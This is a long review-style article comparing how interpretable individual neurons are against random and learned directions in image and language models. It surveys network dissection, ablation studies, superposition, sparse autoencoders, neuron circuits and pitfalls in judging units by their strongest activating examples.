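Network dissection can find only concepts that are in Broden. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, which Broden doesn't label. The method can also miss a unit that is more specific than Broden's labels. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap so little with the label "chair" that it might not count as a detector, even if its meaning was clear to a person.

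These gaps can cause both interpretable units and interpretable random directions to be missed, so they do not by themselves explain the 80% fall. They would explain it only if random directions tended to match clear concepts that Broden lacks and units tended to match concepts it includes. That seems unlikely for a vocabulary of ordinary English words, but neither paper tests it.

The method also examines one axis at a time, so it misses a concept that a group of units represents jointly. A random direction is unlikely to weight those units correctly, so it would miss the concept too. Even if random axes score low, there could therefore still be interpretable directions that are neither units nor random.

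The choice of a 0.5% threshold affects the labels. The program found fewer objects with a stricter threshold, and matched units to broad categories such as colours and textures with a looser one. For example, one unit was most selective for paintings and another for horses, but at a loose threshold the best label for both was "brown". Zhou, Bau and colleagues prefer a strict threshold because it shows what is distinctive about each unit. However, a label chosen at 0.5% describes only a unit's strongest responses and may reveal little about the other 99.5%.

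The IoU cut-off of 0.04 seems to matter less. Changing it altered the number of detectors, but Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of the networks stayed the same. They also counted distinct concepts rather than matching units, which could penalise a rotated layer in which several axes match the same concept.

### Removing a unit or a random direction

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises the more basic objection that overlap with a label does not show what a unit does in the network. A unit might be active on beds without helping the network recognize bedrooms. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* made this a serious possibility by finding that removing selective units does little harm to overall accuracy.

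Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, tested this by removing units one at a time and measuring accuracy for each class of image. One conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes was selective for beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Large drops in a few classes barely change the average over all 365. More than half of the units in the layer caused a drop of over 10% for at least one class when removed.

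Removing any direction might harm some class, however, so they also removed random ones. Removing a direction v changes the layer's output to

f(x) − ⟨f(x), v⟩v.

Removing the component of f(x) along v sets only one unit to zero if v is that unit's axis, but changes nearly all the units a little if v is random. The random directions come from a rotation of the whole layer, which makes the comparison quite fair. A rotation preserves the length of f(x), so the squared values along the 256 new axes have the same total as those along the 256 units. Removing a random direction therefore takes away as much squared length, on average, as removing a unit.

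For each removal, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recorded the drop in accuracy for the class most affected. Removing single units caused larger drops than removing random directions, in both AlexNet and a small ResNet. Removing units also reduced overall accuracy slightly more, but the researchers had to magnify that difference a thousandfold to make it visible in their graph. So units differ from random directions mainly in that removing them causes losses more concentrated in particular classes, as one would expect if training had given units specialised roles.

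The same measurements support the earlier result that batch normalisation reduced the amount of class-specific information in each unit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had a stronger effect. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues switched off half the conv5 channels at random in each training batch, the network spread information about each class over many units, and network dissection found far fewer detectors in the layer. One plausible reason is that a network cannot rely on a single unit to detect beds if that unit is switched off half the time.

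Even in the ordinary AlexNet, no class depended on just one unit. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

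## The view that learned directions beat both units and random directions

Random directions are a weak baseline. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer, the original units matched far more labelled concepts than the random axes did, but another set of directions might have matched even more. The removal experiments gave weak evidence for this. No class of scene depended on a single unit, so a direction that combined several units with the right weights might have represented the class better than any one of them.

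People who hold the third view therefore try to explain learned directions instead of individual units. Testing this view requires comparing units with learned directions, because learned directions could still be better even if units easily beat random directions or scored well on an absolute scale, such as a rater's marks out of ten.

### How superposition makes units polysemantic

The theoretical case rests on superposition. Text and photographs involve far more useful concepts than a layer has units, and most of these concepts are absent from any given input. A layer of n units can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but if a small, fixed amount of overlap is allowed, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with n. If representing concepts along these overlapping directions lowers the loss despite some confusion between them, training will tend to produce such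 representations.

Suppose that a layer has four units and six concepts to represent, and that training gives each concept its own pair of units:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| tree | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| lamp | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| boat | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| bed | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

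Unit 1 fires equally for dogs, cars and trees, so it looks polysemantic. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) is much easier to interpret. Its value is 1 for a dog, 0.5 for the four concepts that share one unit with dogs, and 0 for a bed. A unit in the next layer that fires only when this value is above 0.75 would detect only dogs.

This works only while the concepts are rare. If a dog and a bed appear in the same picture, all four units have the value 0.71 and all six concept directions have the value 1, so the next layer's input does not determine which concepts are present. The overlaps are smaller in a large layer. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04. If ten other concepts are present at full strength, together they shift a concept's value by about √(10/512) ≈ 0.14.

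The example also shows how units can be more interpretable than random directions and still be the wrong axes. Unit 1 at least divides the six concepts cleanly into two groups of three, while a random direction usually gives them six different values with no clear gap. Finding fewer detectors after a rotation is therefore compatible with superposition.

Superposition predicts polysemantic units, but finding such units is only weak evidence for it, because networks can also produce them in another way. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, went as far as training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they imagine a model with a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally likely concepts, A to D, each followed by a different word.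 If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain of the next word in a quarter of cases and guesses among three words in the rest, so its loss is

¼ · 0 + ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Because this loss is the lower one, training leads to the neuron that mixes two concepts. No learned direction could separate A from B here, because the neuron's value is the same for both.

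### Learned directions in image networks

Some learned directions summarise a family of related units. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, recorded activations from the first two layers of Inception v1 on a million images. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) to these activations. ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent and, unlike PCA, does not force them to be perpendicular. For each direction, they generated a series of images from one end to the other and looked for a property that changed across the series. They expected to find seven properties, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between green and red. ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second.

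However, Dey and colleagues took their list of expected properties from an earlier catalogue of individual neurons in the same network. Their result shows that a few directions can summarise many readable units, but not that the directions are easier to read. They also acknowledge that interpreting the images is subjective and prone to confirmation bias.

A later paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, makes the stronger claim that explanations based on single neurons are both less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components. An explanation is complete if it accurately reflects what the network does, and interpretable if people can understand it. The comparison used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the kind of network in which Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single neurons and random directions.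 The paper attributes its result to the way AlexNet spreads its representations across many neurons.

Part of the advantage in completeness may follow from how PCA works, since the first k principal components always capture at least as much of the variance in the activations as any k units. The components are also perpendicular, so a layer never has more of them than it has units. They may well be better axes than the units, but they cannot be the directions that superposition describes, which outnumber the units and are not all perpendicular.

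*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, by Klindt and colleagues, includes methods that allow overlap. They scored directions by adapting an earlier experiment on single units, replacing its human participants with a program. In the original experiment, which cost $12,000, each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The program picks whichever new image is more similar to the nine strongly activating ones according to LPIPS, a measure that compares the activations two images cause in a separate trained network.

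The program's judgments matched people's only moderately well, scoring at most 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. It reached that score in the earlier parts of a ResNet50 and was less reliable deeper in the network. The main comparison therefore uses only an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The interpretability index of a direction u is the average similarity between the five images with the highest values along u.

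They computed this index for the layer's 256 units and for directions from PCA, ICA, a sparse autoencoder, K-means and one other method. K-means sorts the activation vectors into K clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction. It did best, with a mean index of −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, on an arbitrary scale. Its directions scored higher than the units whether K was 128, 256 or 512, so the advantage did not come from having more directions than units.

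Another test split the units into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half, then ran K-means on each half separately. In both halves, the directions K-means found scored higher than the units, and the two sets of directions scored about equally well. Units that look like noise individually can therefore carry interpretable information in combination, as the third view predicts.

The scoring method somewhat favours K-means, because K-means finds groups of images that the network represents in similar ways, and the index measures whether a second network also represents the top images similarly. The people in the original experiment judged only units, so no human scores exist for the learned directions. The learned directions' advantage was also largest when the program measured similarity by colour, and shrank when it used visual structure or object category. The result is therefore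 less informative about concepts such as "dog" or "lamp", the ones that a random rotation destroyed in network dissection. The main comparison also includes no random directions, so it doesn't show where they would rank against learned directions and units.

### Splitting a small language model into features

For language models, the best-known case for learned directions comes from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied a transformer with a single layer, whose MLP has 512 neurons. One of these neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They set out to rewrite each vector of activations x as

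x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … ,

where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ(x) is how active that direction's "feature" is on the input, and b is a constant vector. When there are more directions than neurons, many different combinations add up to the same x. The problem has a useful answer only if few features are active at once, so they trained a sparse autoencoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …).

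The first term measures the error in the reconstructed activations x̂, and the second penalizes active features, with λ setting the strength of the penalty.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion points in text, concentrating on one with 4,096 features. More powerful algorithms exist for this kind of problem, but they worried that these might recover features that the network cannot use. A sparse autoencoder computes in much the same way as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at separating overlapping features.

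In a study by Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 on a rating scale that ran up to 14. Cammarata recounts that a 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the typical feature, by contrast, was interpretable. Units therefore did badly both by an absolute standard and in comparison with learned directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* made a similar case in the same year.

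The result may not extend to larger models, whose neurons could be easier to interpret. One would expect more unrelated features to share each neuron in a model that has only 512 neurons to represent everything in its training text. The autoencoder also has 4,096 features, so each can respond to a narrower range of text than any of the 512 neurons could. Narrower ranges are easier to describe, so part of the gap may come from the number of features and not from their directions. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are made of such features or whether the features are just a convenient description.

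Researchers can also look for better axes in a model's weights, without running any text through it. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start with the effect of a neuron's weights on each word in the model's vocabulary. They observe that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis, which is the average of (z − μ)⁴/σ⁴ over a set of numbers z with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Kurtosis is large when a few words have extreme values and the rest have values near the average. Their method searches for rotations of the weights that produce this pattern. It treats a typical neuron as a mixture to be separated, but it relies on the fact that some neurons already look like the separated directions it is meant to find.

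### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly. Studies of circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a task, had often used MLP outputs as the "neuron" baseline. The MLP adds these outputs to the residual stream after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. The outputs have no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect their individual coordinates to be meaningful. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations from before the matrix is applied.

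Their main test was the agreement of subject and verb in Llama 3.1 8B. Given the words "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the measure m is the difference between its scores for the two verbs. They estimated how much each component affected m, kept the most influential ones as the circuit C, and held everything else at its average value. The circuit's faithfulness is

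(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with every component held at its average. If the intact model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. They applied the same formula to the rest of the model with the circuit held at its averages, where a good circuit leaves a score near 0.

Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. That gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, a better way of estimating each component's influence that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores, counting a neuron separately at each word position where it mattered. The autoencoders,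 which need training and reconstruct the activations only approximately, no longer had an advantage on this task.

Neurons tied with learned directions in this comparison. The result also gives some evidence about arbitrary axes, because the coordinates of the MLP outputs did far worse. Those coordinates are not random directions in the space of neurons, but the architecture does not single them out.

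A small circuit of 200 neurons could control the verb without any of the neurons making sense to a person, so Arora and colleagues also examined how the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. Their criticism of the older baselines does not apply to Bricken and colleagues, who had used activations from the start and still found neurons hard to interpret.

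The difference between activations and outputs suggests that superposition could occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to compress is much greater, but not among the MLP neurons. One of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise from overlapping concepts. Another is that a method for breaking a model's weights into working parts produced fewer parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers need learned directions to interpret the residual stream but can interpret the MLPs one neuron at a time.

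### One main job per neuron

Cammarata goes further and argues that the classic examples of superposition were misreadings. The most famous is the Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the new explanation that the neuron responds to a V shape cats and cars share.

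The second example was more important to the theory because it seemed to show superposition happening. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature spread across a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example. This is a serious objection. In the four-unit example, the overlap between concepts is harmless only because something in the next layer reads the right direction. If nothing reads the car feature's direction, the feature is only interfering with the dog neurons.

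Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with the same model size and training data, but with changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Because the number of neurons stayed the same, a shortage of them cannot explain why the original ones were hard to interpret. Results were similar for versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

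In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. About 7% more had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Results from 2023 were much lower. The median score in the one-layer model was 0, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

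Better models and tools may have contributed, but so has a different way of counting. The two poles are counted separately, so a neuron with one role when positive and an unrelated role when negative counts as two clean poles. The estimate also depends on how far down the range of activations one looks. One neuron, for example, activates most strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata acknowledges these problems, calls the essay a working hypothesis, and warns against treating the number as precise.

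The hardest part of the count is deciding whether two jobs are related. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new jobs from an old one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two unrelated jobs, even though watching it develop would show one job expanding. They would have a point, because the label "iy" doesn't predict that the neuron fires on "do it yourself".

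A looser definition of relatedness would also make random directions look more interpretable. The 90% figure measures neurons against an absolute standard, so on its own it cannot show that they are more interpretable than random directions or sparse autoencoder features. The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues adds a comparison with random directions.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap take a different route, judging a neuron by what it contributes instead of by what makes it fire. When neuron i has the activation aᵢ(x), it adds

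aᵢ(x)wᵢ

to the residual stream, where wᵢ is a fixed vector in the model's weights. The input changes only how much of wᵢ the neuron adds, and whether it adds or subtracts it. So a neuron could fire on a hundred unrelated inputs and still make the same contribution every time, as the "John" neuron does for a password cracker and a Gospel.

They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This again evaluates neurons on their own, without comparing them to random or learned directions. Neurons could also still be hard to predict from their inputs, because knowing that a neuron promotes "John" does not tell anyone when it will fire. Bricken and colleagues had required that people understand both when a feature is active and what it does, and that the two explanations agree.

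Two further findings counter other reasons for abandoning neurons. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which is consistent with the fact being spread out, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model can therefore spread a fact over many neurons that remain interpretable.

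On this account, the two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest. A neuron is an axis of the MLP's activation space, but its output vector wᵢ is a direction in the residual stream, and usually not an axis there. The model learns that direction during its own training, so someone who reads the stream through neurons' output vectors is also using learned directions, without needing a second network to find them.

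In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, without any further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Learned directions therefore keep an advantage in detection, at least when labelled examples are available. For steering a model's behaviour, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

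### Objections to the defence of neurons

Cammarata's essay drew criticism within days. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

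Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because they measure different things. A person could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons work together to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This is close to the question of whether learned directions are more interpretable than neurons, since a learned direction is one kind of combination.

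Measurements by inneratom-ai give an idea of how large the combinations are. For each token (a word or word fragment), inneratom-ai kept the most active neurons in every layer, set the others to zero, and found how many the model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
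| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a full account of one token in the largest model would still involve 286,000 neurons. Circuits for a single task can be far smaller, like the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because they only have to preserve one choice between two words.

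These counts do not test whether a given neuron is readable, and inneratom-ai did not measure how many random or learned directions it would take to do the same thing. They plan a separate labelling study to check the 90% claim. They also found a reason to be careful with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. Neurons in an expert can look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens by K-means instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

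The choice of text also matters more broadly. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers took up this work partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and asks about the prompts they use to test their explanations. A neuron with one main role in ordinary text may have another on rare inputs that an audit never sampled. Learned directions carry the same risk, and perhaps a greater one, because a sparse autoencoder's directions depend on the text used to train it, while the neurons stay the same whatever text a researcher chooses.

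## What the strongest examples of a direction can show

Supporters of all three views have used the strongest examples of a unit or direction as evidence of what it means, and Szegedy and colleagues used only this evidence. It can't be used to distinguish units from random directions if nearly every direction has strongest examples that resemble one another. Whether they do depends mostly on how the inputs are distributed in activation space.

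### Why clusters make almost any direction look meaningful

Suppose that a collection contains ten classes of 1,000 images each, and that a layer gives images of the same class similar activations. The activations of an image x in class c are the class average m(c) plus the image's own deviation d(x), so its value along a random direction v is

⟨f(x), v⟩ = ⟨m(c), v⟩ + ⟨d(x), v⟩.

The first term is the same for every image in the class, and the second varies from image to image. We assume that both are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 for the class averages and 1 for the images within a class.

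One class must have the highest average along v, even though v has nothing to do with any of the classes. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54 on average, and the second largest is about 1.00. Multiplying by 3 puts the top two class averages near 4.6 and 3.0. Nine images out of 1,000 lie more than about 2.4 standard deviations above their class average, so the nine strongest images of the top class exceed about 7.0. An image from the second class would have to lie 4.0 standard deviations above its own average to exceed 7.0, which has a probability of about 0.00003. The second class should therefore have about 0.03 images above 7.0, so all nine of the strongest images should come from the top class. If that class is dogs, anyone who sees only those nine images will call v a dog detector.

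Given how the gap between the top two classes varies across directions, roughly six in ten random directions would have all nine images from a single class, and most of the others would mix two classes. A person could still caption a mixed set by joining two descriptions with "or".

The clusters do not need to be this tight:

| Spread of class averages | Spread within a class | Top class's share of the nine strongest images |
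|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | all 9 |
| 1 | 1 | about 7 |
| 0.3 | 1 | about 3 |

Even when the two spreads are equal, one class supplies most of the strongest images. The tail of a normal distribution falls so steeply that a class with a modestly higher average has far more of the extreme values. The strongest images come from many classes only when the classes overlap almost completely.

The MNIST test set has about 1,000 images of each of the ten digits, so the example is close to one of the two comparisons Szegedy and colleagues made in 2013. The rows of images they printed look much as the calculation predicts. One random direction's row is all 2s, another is 5s with a single 0, and a third mixes 3s and 2s. The rows for units are no purer. One is nearly all 2s, but the others mix 2s with 6s, 5s with 0s and 6s, and 5s with 6s and 9s. The captions describe strokes rather than digits, but images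 of the same digit share strokes.

### An illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into the same problem with text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, places a special marker at the start of each text, and researchers often use the last layer's vector at that position as a summary of the whole text. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a version in which this vector has 768 coordinates, and they treated each coordinate as a neuron.

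They used sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Annotators read the sentences with the highest values for a unit and noted any patterns. They did the same for random directions and for sets of sentences picked at random. The random sets were the control missing in 2013, because any pattern found in them could not have come from the network.

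Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a unit could seem to stand for a single, simple concept in one dataset and for a different, equally clear concept in another. Annotators identified an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit, whereas a unit with one stable meaning would have one. The same illusion arose for random directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. Common text collections contain only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, so each collection has its own limited set of patterns. BERT also places sentences with related meanings close together, so the sentences farthest along a direction often come from one group of similar sentences. Finally, annotators make mistakes and sometimes see a pattern where none exists.

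The first two causes amount to the cluster calculation applied to text. In the example with ten classes, deleting the top class from the collection doesn't change the direction or the network. But the nine strongest images now come from the class whose average is 3.0, and their values exceed about 5.4. The next class, with an average near 2.0, should supply only about 0.3 images above that level. A reader who would have called the direction a "dog detector" might now call it a "car detector", based on images that look just as convincing.

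Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish patterns that hold across all kinds of text, patterns that hold within one dataset, and patterns that hold only in a small region of the activation space. A label such as "legal language" normally implies that the pattern holds across all kinds of text, but a reader cannot confirm this from the strongest sentences in one dataset.

Shone and Dunlap cite this paper when they list the dependence of explanations on the dataset among the reasons the field moved away from neurons. The paper is weak evidence against neurons in particular. Its 768 coordinates belong to the residual stream, not the middle of an MLP, so no activation function singles them out. One would expect them to look much like random directions, and that tells us little about MLP neurons. The paper is stronger evidence against the method of interpreting a direction by its strongest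 examples. Researchers often label a sparse autoencoder's features this way too, and those labels could also change with the dataset.

### When a new dataset changes the label

The choice of dataset also affects the labels that automated methods give to neurons in image models. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) ran network dissection with two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that responded strongly enough to receive a label with either dataset, 69 received very different labels from the two.

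A neuron that detects two things might get a different label from each dataset. The researchers checked how many neurons passed the usual overlap threshold of 0.04 for both of their labels. Only 7 of the 69 did, so ordinary polysemanticity explains few of the changes in label.

This result undermines the individual labels more than it undermines the 2017 rotation experiment. Bau and colleagues scored the original units and the rotated axes on the same images with the same labels. Many of the units might get different labels with another dataset, but that alone would not explain why rotated axes match far fewer concepts. The rotation is still worth repeating with a second set of labels to see whether the size of the drop depends on the choice of labels.

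The issue came up again in November 2026, after Tigges and colleagues reported that short descriptions could predict when neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fire. testingthewaters, who questioned their choice of prompts, listed kinds of text on which to repeat the tests:

- novel patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself;
- random words strung together;
- rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour;
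- system prompts and other texts given special emphasis in training;
- malicious prompts, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

All of these are uncommon in ordinary text, so they could reveal clusters that have few or no examples in a normal sample. testingthewaters also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

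In one test, Tigges and colleagues had a model write new text from a neuron's description, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to explain as an accident of the corpus, because the description had to identify something that also drives the neuron in new text. But the test does not rule out a second, unrelated trigger. A neuron that responds to both tornadoes and tax law could pass with a description that mentions only tornadoes.

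### Looking at the whole range

Judging a direction on more of its values exposes what the nine strongest images hide. Take the random direction from the ten-class example again, call the top class "dogs", and lower the cut-off for counting an image as detected:

| Cut-off | Images above it | Share of them that are dogs | Share of all dogs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 9 | about 100% | 0.9% |
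| 4.6 | about 560 | 90% | 50% |
| 3.0 | about 1,630 | 58% | 95% |

No cut-off does well on both measures. At 7.0 the direction misses 99% of the dogs, and at 3.0 it picks up nearly 700 images of other things. By contrast, a unit whose value averaged 10 for dogs and 0 for every other class, again with a spread of 1, would separate the dogs almost perfectly at a cut-off of 5. But the nine strongest images would all be dogs for both the unit and the random direction, so a person comparing the two rows would see no difference. The rotated axis that looked like a head detector to Zhou, Bau and colleagues may be a real example of a direction whose strongest images make it look more selective than it is.

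Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs causing lower activations are often very different from those causing the highest. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts and testing how well that description predicts the neuron's activations on new images. Such a description could give "dog" a large weight and "fur" a smaller one.

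Tigges and colleagues find that neurons exert most of their influence at high activations, which seems to contradict this, but they count any activation above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd as high. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the top 3% is 300 million tokens, whereas someone reading the strongest examples might look at twenty. The two papers also study different kinds of network, so weak activations may matter less in language models than in image networks. Either way, the few strongest examples are a tiny fraction of the inputs that matter.

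*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that image networks use several ranges of activation to make decisions. Its method divides a neuron's activations into ranges and finds a separate explanation for each. This describes the neuron more fully, but it makes "interpretable" harder to define, because a neuron might have a clear meaning in one range and none in another.

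Examples from the middle of the activation range can be informative. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model that the researchers already knew had learned a bias. Examples from the middle of the range revealed the bias, but the strongest examples did not. The researchers then used mid-range examples to find images that broke a misleading pattern in the training data, and retrained the model to do better on those images.

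In principle, the strongest examples can mislead completely. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows how to build a network in which the natural images that most strongly activate a unit do not match what the unit usually responds to. Its theoretical results on the limits of feature visualisation, the practice of generating an image that activates a unit as much as possible, also extend to the strongest examples from a dataset. The construction proves that a unit's strongest examples do not guarantee what it responds to at lower activations, whether or not ordinary training produces such units.

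### Counting mistakes in both directions

A description of a neuron can be wrong in two ways. The neuron may stay silent on inputs that fit the description, or it may fire on inputs that do not. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both by treating the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires:

precision = (inputs that fit the description and make the neuron fire) / (all inputs that fit the description)

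recall = (inputs that fit the description and make the neuron fire) / (all inputs that make the neuron fire).

Asking what a neuron's strongest examples have in common is like estimating precision only at the top of the neuron's activation range. It does not test recall, because it leaves out dogs that don't activate the "dog neuron".

Huang and colleagues applied both measures to 300 neurons, chosen at random from about 1,700 whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8 on an earlier test. Even these descriptions had high error rates. As a baseline, the researchers also paired descriptions with randomly chosen neurons, which shows how well a vague or common description would score even for the wrong neuron.

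Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested scoring methods on neurons with known functions, such as those in a network's final layer that each represent one class. A good method should score each neuron's correct explanation above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, precision alone averaged 0.80 and recall 0.67.

False positives matter more when a neuron rarely fires. Tigges and colleagues report that a model using their descriptions could distinguish passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Suppose that a neuron fires in 1% of passages and that the model is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it does not. In 10,000 passages, the model would flag 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, but also 495 of the 9,900 that do not. Only 16% of the flagged passages would then be correct.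 The description could still be useful, but it would be much less complete than the 95% figure suggests.

Random text is also an easy contrast. If a neuron fired only for recipes with wine, the description "cooking" would still be enough to tell those recipes from random passages. A harder test would include recipes without wine, which share the topic but would not make the neuron fire.

### Controls for the people who judge

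Better measures do not help much if the judges know what they hope to find. Morcos and Leavitt recommend comparing striking examples with a meaningful baseline and showing where those examples lie in the full distribution of values.

A blind comparison would keep raters' hopes from biasing the result. Raters would see shuffled, unlabeled sets of examples from units, random directions and random samples of the data. The random samples would measure how readily raters find themes in anything, and the random directions would measure how much clusters add to that. The result would be evidence that the axes are special only if units did better than random directions.

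Such a comparison could use a small sample. Suppose again that 90% of units but only 60% of random directions have coherent strongest examples. With 32 of each, chosen at random, a standard statistical test would detect the difference about four times out of five. The 2013 paper showed four of each per network.

An untrained network would be another useful control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons.

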